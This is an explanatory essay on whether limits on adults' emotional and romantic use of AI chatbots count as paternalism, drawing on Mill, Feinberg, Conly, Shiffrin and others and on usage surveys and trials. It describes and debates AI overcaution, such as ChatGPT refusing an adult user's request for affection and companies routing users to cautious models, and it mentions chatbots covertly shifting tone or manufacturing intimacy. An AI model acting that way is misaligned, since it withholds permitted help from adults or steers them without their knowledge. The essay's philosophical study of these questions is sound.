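# Paternalism and autonomy in limits on adults' emotional use of AI

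## What does it mean to restrict an adult's emotional use of AI?

Emotional use of AI means using an AI system for comfort, companionship, friendship, romance or sexual conversation. Millions of adults now use chatbots this way, some through apps built for the purpose and many more through general assistants such as ChatGPT. AI companies and governments increasingly limit what these users can do. Some limits are meant to protect children or other people, while others are meant to protect adult users from their own choices. Moral philosophers call the second kind of interference paternalism and have long argued about it.

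In a typical case from August 2025, a Reddit user wrote that ChatGPT, which they had treated as an "AI husband" for ten months, had rejected them for the first time. OpenAI had just replaced the chatbot's model, GPT-4o, with GPT-5. When the user tried to share their feelings, the chatbot replied that it could not continue the conversation and that they deserved "genuine care and support from people who can be fully and safely present". If the user was an adult, this is a clear example of a restriction, because the chatbot refused their request for affection on the ground that they would be better off with something else.

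### How common emotional use is

Estimates of how many adults use AI for emotional purposes depend heavily on how the question is asked. The highest recent American figure comes from the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey that Elon University ran with the polling firm YouGov in May 2026. It found that 27% of adult internet users had used a chatbot for a social or emotional purpose in the previous six months. The survey defined these purposes broadly and included entertainment, which 66% of that group reported. Within the same group, 20% had turned to a chatbot when lonely, and 9%, or about 2.4% of all adult internet users, had used one for romantic chat.

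Surveys that ask narrower questions find lower rates of use. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. About half didn't use chatbots, and one in ten used them for emotional support. A chart from the same survey, Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), shows that 4% used them for companionship. Emotional support is much more common among young adults, as the title of Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) indicates.

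British figures look higher at first. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that 33% of a representative sample of 2,028 people had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Enock and Margetts's *Large Language Models in the UK* (July 2026) gives a similar figure, 31%, but for regular users of language models (the technology behind chatbots) rather than the whole public.

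Records of actual conversations point to much lower shares. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, defines "affective" conversations as personal exchanges motivated by emotional or psychological needs, from advice on a friendship to sexual role-play. In *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025), these made up 2.9% of conversations, and companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%. For ChatGPT, the United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* cites 1.9% of messages for relationships and personal reflection, and another 0.4% for games and role-play. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) classified about 6% of some 639,000 conversations as requests for personal guidance, but most of those concerned health, careers or money. Relationships accounted for 12% of the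 requests, or roughly 0.7% of all conversations.

The surveys and the records can both be right, because surveys count people and the records count conversations or messages. Someone who asks ChatGPT for recipes all year and for comfort once counts as an emotional user in a survey but adds very little to the emotional share of the records. Similarly, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users but 0.03% of messages show heightened attachment. The records also cover general assistants but not the apps that people download specifically for company. Emotional use therefore seems to be occasional for a large minority of adults and central for a small one, though even a small percentage of hundreds of millions of users is a lot of people.

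### Companion chatbots and general-purpose assistants

Companion chatbots such as Replika are built for a continuing relationship. They have names, personalities and memories, and many let the user choose the voice and whether the character may flirt, as Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026) describes. Most are free at first and charge for extras such as voice calls. A general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is built for many tasks, and some users choose to use it for companionship.

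Some adults deliberately seek a relationship with a chatbot. The Oman Observer's *She fell in love with ChatGPT. Then she ghosted it* follows a woman who used ChatGPT's personalization settings to tell it to respond as her boyfriend. More often, it seems, the relationship grows out of other uses. In *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT*, Lee, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people with AI companions on general-purpose systems, and none reported having set out to form a romance. They had started with job applications, work advice or creative writing. Anthropic noticed a similar pattern in its data, with coaching or counselling occasionally turning into companionship in longer exchanges, according to Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025).

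In the Elon University survey, 83% of the people who used AI socially or emotionally had used ChatGPT, and 8% had used Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. A rule for "companion apps" therefore misses most emotional use. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by defining a companion by what it does for the user, whatever its designer intended. But a rule based on that definition covers any assistant that a user confides in, and the operator can identify those users only by examining their conversations.

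### The kinds of restriction and who imposes them

The table lists the main restrictions from the mildest to the most severe.

| Restriction | What it means for the adult user | Who can impose it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The app states that the companion is software, or warns of risks | App operator; the state can require it |
| Break reminder | A message interrupts a long session, and the user can dismiss it | App operator; the state can require it |
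| Changed default | A romantic or sexual mode starts switched off, and the user can switch it on | App operator; the state can require it |
| Limit on what the model says | The chatbot declines certain requests, such as sexual role-play | Model developer, through training; app operator, through instructions and filters; the state can require it |
| Safety routing | The system automatically passes a sensitive conversation to a more cautious model | App operator; the state can require it |
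| Escalation to other people | The operator alerts someone else, such as a relative or an emergency service | App operator; the state can require it |
| Age check | The user must prove their age or accept an estimate of it, and loses access on failing or refusing | App operator or app store; the state can require it |
| Removal of a feature or model | The option disappears for every user | Model developer, app operator or app store |
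| Legal ban | The law forbids companies to offer the service, or adults to use it | State |

The order roughly reflects how much choice each restriction leaves an adult who wants to continue. Escalation may not change the conversation itself, but an adult who has told a chatbot a secret may mind a call to a relative far more than losing a feature.

The severity of a restriction also depends on who imposes it. The model developer trains the system, and the app operator runs the product that people see. OpenAI does both, but many apps run on another company's model, and the developer's limits then affect the users of all those apps. An app store controls listings and age ratings. Knox and colleagues note that when a sexually explicit companion character launched in the Grok app, the app's iOS version was reportedly rated for users as young as 12. The state can compel all of these companies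 at once. When a single company removes a feature, some users go elsewhere. Futurism's *404 Boyfriends* reported that after the change to GPT-5, some users tried to move their chatbot partners to another AI company. A legal ban removes that option, at least among companies that obey it.

### When a restriction is paternalistic

Autonomy is a person's capacity and right to run their own life by their own values. Paternalism is a particular way of interfering with it. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, proposes that one party acts paternalistically towards another when three conditions hold:

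1. The act, or the failure to act, interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
2. The other person has not consented to it.
3. The party acts only because it believes that this will improve the other person's welfare, or otherwise promote their interests, values or good.

Interference is the hardest of these to establish. Dworkin imagines a father who distrusts one child's judgement about money and leaves that child's share to a sibling, to spend on the child's behalf. The child had no legal claim to the money, so Dworkin doubts that the father has interfered with anyone's liberty. OpenAI could give the same reply to the user on Reddit, since users have no legal claim to an AI husband. Other philosophers use broader definitions. The one in *Internal and External Paternalism* also covers interference with a person's decision-making. This broader definition suits chatbots better,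 because a few companies supply most of these conversations and their settings largely determine an adult's options.

Consent is easier to judge. Dworkin's condition requires only that consent be absent, so it also covers people who don't know they are being steered. A company meets this condition if it routes a grieving user to a more cautious model without telling them. An adult who sets a one-hour limit in the app has consented to it, so enforcing the limit is not paternalistic, even if they would now prefer to keep talking. Knox and colleagues make a related distinction between first-order and second-order agency. Giving a cigarette to a smoker who wants to quit satisfies their immediate desire but goes against their wish about what kind of life to lead.

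Laws that limit adults' emotional use of AI mostly act on companies, not users. Dworkin calls it impure paternalism when a state restricts one group to protect another, as when it stops firms from making cigarettes in order to protect smokers. The justification is still paternalistic if the smokers know the risk and accept it. By the same reasoning, a ban on selling romantic chatbots to informed adults is paternalistic towards those adults, even if only the seller can be punished.

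Philosophers also divide paternalism by whether the person's choice is voluntary. Soft paternalism permits interference only when a choice is uninformed, coerced, manipulated or otherwise not voluntary, or when someone needs to find out whether it is voluntary. In John Stuart Mill's example, as Dworkin retells it, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge and does not understand the language of the people who could warn him. They may hold him back until they know that he understands the danger, but they must then let him cross if he still wants to. Suppose a man tells a companion app that he has booked a flight to meet the woman he believes is typing its replies. The operator practises soft paternalism if it stops the role-play, explains that no such woman exists and lets him resume if he still wants to.

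Hard paternalism overrides a choice that is informed and voluntary. Lee and colleagues interviewed a practising family therapist who described loving an AI companion "even knowing that he's not human and he doesn't love me back". If a company ended that relationship for the therapist's own good, because it thought such love is bad for people whatever they know about it, that would be hard paternalism.

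A nudge changes how options are presented to steer people while leaving every option open. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who brought the idea into public policy, add that a nudge must not significantly change anyone's economic incentives. A companion app nudges users towards friendship if its romantic mode is off by default but has a visible switch to turn it on. Sunstein also counts reminders, warnings and disclosures as nudges, so the three mildest rows of the table belong in this category. Thaler and Sunstein call their approach "libertarian paternalism", but Dworkin points out that a warning label on a cigarette packet does not interfere with any smoker's liberty. On his definition, such measures are mostly not paternalistic. They become paternalistic when opting out becomes difficult, for instance when the switch is five menus deep or the break reminder locks the screen for an hour.

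### Other motives for the same rule

Dworkin's condition about motive matters a great deal because a company or a legislature can adopt the same rule for reasons unrelated to the adult user's good.

A restriction may be meant to protect third parties, most obviously spouses. Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates* reports a survey of 2,431 US adults aged 18 to 30, in which 15% of those who were dating, engaged or married regularly chatted with an AI romantic companion. This figure indicates how many partners might be affected, but it doesn't measure harm to them. One person interviewed by Lee and colleagues had a husband who at one point asked for the AI relationship to stop, while another had a wife who did not mind.

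Protecting minors is a separate aim, although it often burdens adults too. An adult who must upload an identity document to use a romantic chatbot gives up some privacy. The adult may reasonably object, but the requirement is not paternalistic, because it is meant to protect children rather than the adult.

A company may also restrict emotional use just to protect itself from lawsuits. Several people whom Lee and colleagues interviewed believed that ChatGPT's guardrails existed to absolve the company of liability and were not genuine safety measures. They had no inside knowledge, so their belief shows that they distrusted the company but doesn't establish its motive. Still, a company can present a restriction that mainly limits its liability as concern for the user, so the wording of a refusal does not reveal why the company wrote it.

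The remaining motive is a moral view of sex or relationships. A legislator may believe that sex with a machine is degrading and that the law should forbid it even if it hurts nobody. Philosophers call this legal moralism. It is easy to confuse with moral paternalism, the view that the law should stop the practice for the user's sake because it corrupts their character. Evidence about loneliness or depression could not settle the matter for a legal moralist, because their objection does not depend on harm.

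One rule often serves several of these purposes. Soon after a mother sued for the wrongful death of her 14-year-old child, Character.AI limited under-18s to two hours a day and moved to end their open-ended chats. The limits protect minors and reduce the company's legal risk. Dworkin raises the same difficulty about legislation, since lawmakers may pass a rule for paternalistic reasons even when other reasons would have been enough to justify it.

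One way to separate the motives for a limit is to remove them one at a time and ask whether the limit would remain. Lee and colleagues note that in October 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would begin to support mature content for users who had verified their age. If a company will lift a limit once it knows a user's age, the limit probably existed at least partly to protect minors. The same test applies to the refusal on Reddit. Suppose that OpenAI had known the user was an adult, that it faced no legal liability, and that the user had no partner to hurt. If the company would still have declined, out of concern for the user and not from distaste for the relationship, the refusal was paternalistic. The user had been calling the chatbot an "AI husband", so the company can hardly have refused because the user didn't know it was an AI. That makes any paternalism here look like the hard kind,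 unless something else had undermined the user's choice.

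## When may a competent adult be restricted for their own good?

Calling a restriction hard paternalism does not settle whether it is wrong. Most countries require seat belts, and prescriptions for some drugs, and both rules override the choices of some adults who understand the risk. Philosophers disagree about what justifies such rules, if anything does. The dispute largely goes back to John Stuart Mill, who in *On Liberty* (1859) opposed requiring a doctor's certificate from everyone buying poison.

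### Mill's harm principle

Mill's harm principle allows society to restrict an adult against their will only to prevent harm to others. In *Introduction*, a survey of the philosophical debate, Coons and Weber quote Mill's statement that a person's own good, "either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". Other people may still advise, argue or keep their distance. Someone can repeatedly tell a friend that having an AI husband is a mistake, and Mill would not count it as interference.

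One of Mill's reasons against restricting adults for their own good is that a voluntary choice is evidence that the person finds the thing desirable, or at least endurable, and outsiders rarely have better evidence. A health official may know how companion chatbots affect people on average, but a widow who uses one knows what her own evenings are like with and without it.

In the chapter on individuality, Mill also argued that people find out which ways of life are good through experiments in living, and that a way of living is valuable partly because it is the person's own. Romance with a chatbot is very new, so the argument applies to it with some force. But other people learn from an experiment only if they can see how it turns out, and most of these relationships are private.

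The power to restrict people can also be abused. Mill warned that governments abuse the power to prevent wrongs more easily than the power to punish them, since almost anything a free person does could make some wrong easier to commit. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg notes in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle* that police could enforce laws against homosexuality only occasionally and at random, which created opportunities for blackmail and private vengeance. Enforcing those laws thoroughly would have required the authorities to look into locked rooms. Chatbot companies typically already have the transcripts, so a government could police romantic conversations with chatbots much more easily.

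Mill's principle protects choices, so it permits interference with someone who isn't really making one. His example is a man about to cross an unsafe bridge, who "does not desire to fall into the river". But Mill allowed force only if the harm was certain and there was no time for a warning. If harm was possible but not certain, he allowed only a warning, because no one but the person crossing can judge whether the reason for crossing is worth the risk. He made exceptions for children, for the delirious and for anyone in a state of "excitement or absorption" that prevents reflection.

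An AI relationship may cause harm but is not certain to, so Mill would normally allow only a warning. He made an exception for people too excited or absorbed to reflect fully. Whether a deep attachment to a chatbot counts as absorption depends partly on how it forms. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of 16 young adults with current or former AI partners, found that the apps' features work together to "manufacture intimacy". Still, Mill can hardly have meant that strong feeling always makes a choice involuntary, since that would rule out most marriages as voluntary choices.

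Mill also made an exception for people who sell themselves into slavery. He thought the law was right to treat such a contract as void, because liberty matters as something a person can go on using, and the slave gives up all future use of it in a single act. Heavy emotional reliance on AI is mostly different. An adult can usually delete the app tomorrow, and Mill took the fact that someone voluntarily stays in a situation as a sign that it suits them. The two cases would be closer if the user had lost the ability to leave.

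Mill gave sellers less protection than buyers. He opposed Maine's prohibition of alcohol because he thought a ban on sales restricted the people who wanted to buy, and he also opposed taxing drink merely to discourage it. But he called alcohol sellers' interest in promoting excess "a real evil", and thought it justified restrictions and guarantees that would otherwise infringe liberty. A company that earns more when lonely customers talk to its AI for longer has much the same interest. On Mill's reasoning, a government may regulate how such a company sells as long as customers remain free to buy.

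Mill also accepted warning labels on poison, since the buyer "cannot wish not to know" that the contents are poisonous. This reasoning fits AI disclosures less neatly, because some users already know that their companion is software and do not want to be reminded during a conversation.

Coons and Weber report a famous objection to Mill's rule against restricting competent adults for their own good. Mill was a utilitarian, who judged rules by their effect on well-being, so he seems to have no reason to forbid a restriction that clearly improves someone's life. Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes one possible answer, which is that a government that cannot reliably tell good restrictions from bad ones does better with a rule against all of them. But if that is the reason for the rule, a government with good enough evidence could claim an exemption.

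### Feinberg's sliding scale

Feinberg based his opposition to hard paternalism on what Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, calls a right of personal sovereignty. On this view, a person's life "belongs to him and to no one else", so that person decides what to do with it, even badly, as long as the decision doesn't directly affect others' interests. Anyone who wants to interfere must therefore show that the choice isn't really the person's own, not just that it is foolish.

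In Feinberg's account, people choose fully voluntarily when they know all the relevant facts and their judgement is not distorted by influences such as coercion, neurotic compulsion, drink or strong excitement. Few choices meet this standard, and Feinberg did not require them to. He thought that Mill's position probably protected even a neurotic man who picks a wife to satisfy his neurotic needs, even if the marriage brings great unhappiness and eventually ends in divorce. If people may marry for reasons like that, unhealthy motives alone cannot justify stopping a romance with a chatbot.

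As Arneson explains, Feinberg argued in his later book *Harm to Self* that the greater and less reversible the possible harm, the more voluntary a choice must be before others have to respect it. Someone who mistakes arsenic for salt therefore needs rescuing, while someone who puts the wrong jam on their toast does not. By this standard, an impulsive choice to spend an evening in romantic role-play is voluntary enough, since the user can stop at any time. A choice to end a marriage for a chatbot would need more careful thought. If a user planned to die to be with an AI companion, Feinberg would permit forcible intervention, because he presumed that a wish for suicide is not voluntary until someone shows otherwise.

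Feinberg's work suggests that a lonely person can freely choose an AI partner, even if loneliness is a kind of pressure. In answer to a similar worry, he argued that a severe headache might undermine consent to a complicated contract but doesn't undermine the decision to take an aspirin, because the headache is the reason for taking it. Loneliness could likewise distort a decision to hand over one's savings without making the wish for company any less genuine. Feinberg would also ask whether the person knew of a less risky way to get the same thing. If not, they should hear about it before deciding.

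Feinberg tested his standard on an imaginary patient, Mr Roe, who asks a doctor for a harmful drug. If Roe wrongly believes that the drug is safe, the state may back the doctor's refusal, since Roe has not chosen the harm. If Roe says that he wants to be harmed, the request is so odd that the state may stop him until he convinces an impartial panel that the choice is voluntary. But Roe might say that the drug will give him so much pleasure that it is worth the harm. Feinberg called this perhaps the most troublesome case. He concluded that the state can hardly declare such a philosophy of life unsound without taking on powers that it would inevitably misuse.

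An informed adult who accepts some risk of isolation in return for an AI partner's company is in the same position as this pleasure-seeking Roe. Other people may find the choice strange, but that alone does not show it is involuntary. Feinberg presumes a choice is involuntary when most calm people would not make it and it is also plainly self-damaging.

Arneson rejects the absolute form of this view. A right can protect something important even when a particular infringement of it does very little harm. A seat belt law and a theocracy that dictates every important decision are both paternalistic, but the theocracy takes away far more self-determination. When a restriction barely affects self-determination and does the person enormous good, Arneson considers it fanaticism to insist on the right. His argument is persuasive for small burdens, such as a break reminder that stays on the screen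 for ten seconds. It gives much less support to ending an adult's relationship, because the choice of a partner is close to the centre of self-determination.

Feinberg's rule also applies only to the criminal law, so it doesn't settle what an AI company may do. He accepted that a government might tax cigarettes partly to discourage smoking, and Arneson finds no clear commitment in Feinberg's work about how private parties should treat one another.

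### The case for more intervention

Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, argue that people often come to a choice without settled preferences, so the default option, the wording and the starting point influence what they choose. They conclude that some paternalism is unavoidable and should steer people towards what will improve their lives while leaving every option open. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein writes, "No website lacks a design." A companion app likewise has to open in some mode, and a user who never looks at the settings will stay in it.

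The philosopher Philipp Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, accepts that some defaults are unavoidable but does not accept that deliberate steering is. A set of choices can have a layout that nobody designed, as many old cities do. An employer can also require every employee to answer a neutrally worded question about whether to join a pension plan. An app could likewise require users to choose for or against romance, although people would soon tire of answering such questions about everything.

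Koralus worries more about scale. A cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level affects one lunch, but AI systems that frame millions of people's decisions could turn gentle paternalism into "a kind of soft totalitarianism". If an assistant became slightly cooler in tone whenever a user showed affection, the user would lose no options but might never find out why the tone had changed. Sunstein himself holds that officials who nudge should be transparent and avoid manipulation, and this hidden change of tone would fail those standards.

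In *Against Autonomy*, Conly (2013) argues that nudges don't go far enough. The usual reason for respecting people's choices is that they are rational and can work out how to reach their own goals, but psychology shows that they make predictable mistakes about this. Education often fails to correct these mistakes, because people only "sort of know" the risks and cannot imagine them vividly enough. Conly concludes that when the result is serious harm, the law should simply prevent it.

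Conly's simplest example is someone about to drink antifreeze, thinking it is a sports drink. Most people would grab the glass even if the drinker refused to believe them. Conly thinks smoking is essentially similar. When she wrote, about 20% of American adults still smoked despite warnings and high prices, and she notes that smokers typically wish they had never started. She would ban cigarettes and trans fats, make restaurants serve smaller portions and limit how much debt a person can run up. She sees no natural boundary between informed and uninformed choices, or between voluntary and involuntary ones, so her only test for a restriction is whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, including the psychological burden on those it restrains.

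Conly's argument would support a ban on AI partners only if the chatbots predictably kept users from getting something they want, such as a human relationship, warnings failed, and the ban did more good than harm. An adult who wants a chatbot's company and gets it has made no mistake about how to reach their goal. Whether such adults are typical is an empirical question, and the analogy with smokers depends on how many users come to regret their choice.

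Perfectionists go further and judge the goal itself. They believe that some ways of living are better than others whatever people prefer, and that governments may promote the better ones. A perfectionist might say that love is worth more when the other person needs you, could have refused you, and chose you. On this view, software can imitate such love, but the imitation would be worth less even if it felt the same. Philosophers often illustrate the point with Robert Nozick's experience machine. A person in the machine floats in a tank while seeming to have wonderful experiences, and many people would not call that a good life.

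Some advice to designers has a similar basis. Knox and colleagues suggest that a companion could tell its user that it feels no distress while offline, so that the user saves their care for relationships where it is really needed.

Human love may well be more valuable than a relationship with an AI, as the perfectionist holds, but it doesn't follow that anyone should ban AI partners. Taking away someone's AI partner does not give them a human one, and for a person with no other prospects, the AI relationship may be the best available. Perfectionism better supports measures that help people meet than measures that leave them without a partner.

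### Objections to intervention

If people in general make predictable errors, as Conly argues, then officials and product managers make them too. They also face pressure from lobbying, lawsuits and the press. Conly accepts that governments will sometimes make bad paternalistic laws, but she expects the good ones to outweigh them. Her expectation is more plausible for rules about trans fats than for rules about love. Officials may be able to detect a mistaken food rule from heart disease figures, but they would have no comparable figures to show that a rule had deprived thousands of people of a relationship that suited them.

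A person's welfare also includes different goods, which can conflict. Feinberg describes a heart patient who could live longer in quiet inactivity but prefers to keep working at something important. The patient has to weigh length of life against what to do with it, so neither choice is simply the healthy one. Similarly, a woman who has left a violent marriage may want affection without another man in the house, and a rule that suits the average user might be wrong for her. Dworkin adds that making one's own decisions may be part of a person's good, in which case statistics on health and mood are not enough to show whether interference made the person better off.

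Another objection is that general restrictions insult the people who would have chosen well. Mill objected to proposals to reduce the number of beer houses because they inconvenienced everyone on account of some people's drinking, and suited only a society that treated its workers "as children or savages". In *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, Cholbi (2016) argues that paternalists insult people by assuming better judgement and taking over decisions that belong to them, which denies them equal standing. Cholbi thinks the wrong is worse when the decision is more central to who the person is, and that overriding someone's goals is generally more objectionable than correcting how they pursue them. Telling an adult whom or what to love is therefore a much greater affront than telling them to fasten a seat belt.

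Fox (2019) criticises theories that make this insult the distinctive wrong of paternalism. Conly's position also suggests a reply to the complaint, since a law based on weaknesses everyone shares does not single anyone out as stupid. This reply works well for seat belt laws, which legislators must also obey, but less well for a ban on AI partners, because legislators who have never wanted one would give up nothing.

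### Relational autonomy

These arguments are mostly about a person deciding alone, with others either interfering or keeping out. On relational accounts of autonomy, however, people can govern their own lives only under certain social conditions, such as having others who take them seriously, enough confidence to trust their own judgement, and real options to choose from. Christman (2014) brings this approach to the debate about paternalism in *Relational Autonomy and the Social Dynamics of Paternalism*.

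Concern for autonomy can support limits on AI companions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes a concern that companions may influence people's beliefs or social surroundings in ways that limit independent decisions, for example by creating emotional dependence. Knox and colleagues argue that companions should encourage their users' relationships with other people, since time with a companion otherwise competes with time for those relationships. If self-government depends on contact with people who disagree with us, a companion that always agrees could gradually weaken it, even though the user chose each conversation freely.

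A relational view of autonomy can also support access to chatbots. The International AI Safety Report also notes that supportive relationships can strengthen autonomy by building confidence and encouraging people to act on their own wishes. For someone who is housebound, or whose family ridicules everything they say, a chatbot may be the only place to practise voicing an opinion or plan a way out. Removing it would then damage the conditions for autonomy that relational theorists want to protect.

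A relational account therefore needs facts about the user's life before it favours either side. If autonomy requires good relationships, isolated people may count as less autonomous, and officials could use their isolation to justify overruling them. Relational theorists can avoid this danger by treating bad social conditions as a reason to improve people's options, not to discount what they say they want.

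### Does refusing to supply a feature interfere with anyone?

Mill, Feinberg and Conly wrote mainly about the state, but many restrictions on emotional use come from companies that decline to offer something. OpenAI abandoned its planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT in March 2026. According to *Large Language Lovers* (2026), the reasons cited included ethical concerns about AI companies' power over people's intimate conversations and desires. Users had no legal claim to the mode, so it is hard to establish interference under Dworkin's definition of paternalism.

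Seana Shiffrin offers a definition of paternalism that does not depend on restricting liberty. Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, quotes it in full. For Shiffrin, one party acts paternalistically towards another when it meets these conditions:

- It aims to affect the other person or their "sphere of legitimate agency", whether by doing something or by failing to.
- It substitutes its own judgement or agency for theirs.
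- It does so about their own interests, or about matters that are legitimately theirs to control.
- It does so because it regards its own judgement or agency on the matter as better than theirs.

Shiffrin adds that someone can act paternalistically while staying within their own rights. In Groll's example, Fatima is losing her hearing but still wants to go to a very loud concert, and she can get there only in her friend Rob's car. Rob hides his keys for her good. Fatima has no right to the car, yet many people would call what Rob did paternalistic. By the same reasoning, a company can be paternalistic with its own product if it withholds romance because it thinks it knows better than its adult users what their love lives should be like.

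This definition still leaves a firm largely free to choose its products. A bookshop that stocks no romance novels is not judging anyone's reading. A company may likewise decide that erotic chat would be expensive to moderate or would put off business customers, which are judgements about its own affairs. Groll also notes that Rob may not be straightforwardly paternalistic if he mainly wants to avoid taking part in Fatima's self-harm. A company could sincerely say the same about emotional reliance.

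Under Shiffrin's definition, a refusal can be paternalistic even if a rival offers the same feature, because her conditions don't mention alternatives. Alternatives do affect how much the refusal burdens the user. If there are dozens of comparable services, the user loses an afternoon setting up a new account. If only a few companies supply the underlying models and all of them refuse, the effect is close to that of a legal ban, even though no legislature has voted for one.

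Cholbi compares two ways a friend might try to make me thrifty. She might ask me not to buy her birthday presents, or she might secretly disable the advertisements on my computer. Cholbi finds the second much more objectionable because it interferes more with my decisions. A company that doesn't let its own app play a romantic partner is like the friend who refuses presents. A model developer that forbids romance in every app built on its model interferes more in other people's affairs, especially if those apps cannot easily switch to another model.

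Groll argues that competent adults have a right that nobody else act solely for their good without their permission, but that this permission can be implicit. Students, for example, implicitly allow a professor to demand drafts that they would rather not write. A company can reasonably assume that most users would welcome being passed to a crisis line when they are suicidal, but it can't easily assume that someone who has just asked for an affectionate reply would welcome a lecture on healthier relationships. In Groll's view, a lack of permission always counts against the act, although a large enough benefit could outweigh it.

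### A lonely adult who wants an AI partner

Suppose a divorced man of 58 lives alone and has few friends. He knows that a chatbot is software and does not love him, and he has read that some users become dependent. He has no partner or children whom the relationship could hurt. He asks a general-purpose assistant to be his girlfriend.

Mill would let the man have his AI companion. His sister may tell him he is wasting his time, and the state may regulate a company that profits from keeping him talking, but neither may stop him. Feinberg would reach the same result by asking whether the choice is really the man's own. Loneliness explains the choice but does not invalidate it, and since he can end the relationship whenever he likes, the choice does not have to be especially well considered. Feinberg would examine it more closely if the man began to risk something he could not get back.

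Sunstein and Thaler would keep the option available and focus on how the app presents it. Romance might be off until the user turns it on, and the app might occasionally suggest that he ring a friend, if he himself would see this as an improvement. Conly's answer would depend on what he ultimately wants. If he wants a human partner, and good evidence showed that chatbots keep men like him from finding one even after a warning, she could support a ban that did more good than harm. If he wants a chatbot, her argument gives no reason to take it away. Arneson would not rule out interference in principle, but the benefit would have to be very large to outweigh the loss of a relationship.

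A perfectionist would think the man is settling for less than he could have, and would want public money to go to clubs, classes and other places where he might meet someone. This view supports banning the chatbot only if the ban would lead him to something better. A relational theorist would ask how the chatbot affects the rest of his life. Talking to the chatbot supports his autonomy if doing so gives him the confidence to see people again, but may be undermining his autonomy if he stops answering his sister's calls.

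Under Shiffrin's definition, a company treats a man paternalistically if it refuses his request for a romantic AI because it believes it is a better judge of his love life than he is. This is true even though the company had no duty to grant the request. Refusing because it does not want to be in the romance business would not be paternalistic.

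## How does emotional use of AI affect adults?

Conly's case for restrictions and Mill's case against them both depend partly on how chatbots affect the people who confide in them. Since 2025, researchers have run several randomized trials, which assign people to different chatbots by chance, so a later difference between the groups is probably due to the chatbot. The effects they found are mostly small. The more worrying results tend to come from studies of people who chose how much to use a chatbot, which are harder to interpret.

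### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that the MIT Media Lab ran with OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss a set personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, a set impersonal topic, or anything they liked. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot (such as distress at being apart from it) and compulsive or otherwise problematic use.

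The differences between the randomly assigned groups were tiny. People who used either voice mode ended the month less lonely than people who typed, by 0.03 or 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4. They were also less dependent, by at most 0.11 on a scale from 1 to 5. People assigned to discuss personal topics ended up 0.03 points lonelier but slightly less dependent than those who talked about whatever they liked.

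Even these results do not rest purely on random assignment, because the researchers calculated them while holding daily use constant. People assigned the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes of use a day and people assigned to type averaged 4.4, so the assignment itself changed daily use. Random assignment therefore no longer ensures that voice users and typists with the same daily use are alike in other ways.

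The trial's best-known result concerns heavy use, which the researchers did not randomize. Participants could talk for as long as they liked beyond the five minutes. Those who talked longer ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier scores. Long conversations may have caused this, but so may events in participants' lives. Someone whose marriage broke down in the second week, for example, would probably have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more.

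The trial also can't show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than not using it, because every participant used it. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did contact with other people, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reported that the people with the worst outcomes on average "were simply those who used ChatGPT the most". This describes the pattern accurately, but it is easy to misread as a finding that heavy use caused the worse outcomes.

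In a companion study of ordinary ChatGPT use, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to detect signs such as affectionate language or requests for support. They then focused on about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Even among them, most rarely or never showed a given sign. The top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Over time, emotional conversations stayed level or became less frequent for most users, but increased for a small group.

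Phang and colleagues also received 4,076 survey responses. Heavy users were slightly more likely than others to call ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority of either group did. An average over all users therefore mainly describes people to whom the chatbot matters little emotionally. The trial has a similar weakness, since only 981 of its 2,539 recruits finished, and those who left may have differed from those who stayed.

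### Warm and flattering chatbots

Companies can choose how friendly a chatbot is, so it matters whether friendliness itself affects people. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute tested this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They adjusted a model's internal calculations to produce five versions of the same chatbot, ranging from cold to warm. The coldest was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in the relationship. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to one version and to discussing either personal matters or British politics. Participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

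The warmer versions made people more attached. On scales from 0 to 100, people who used them felt about 10 points better understood than people who used the colder versions, and about 6 points sadder when conversations ended. They were also more likely to want AI companionship in future. Yet they enjoyed the warmer versions less over time. The warmer versions were 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session but only 4 points more in the twentieth.

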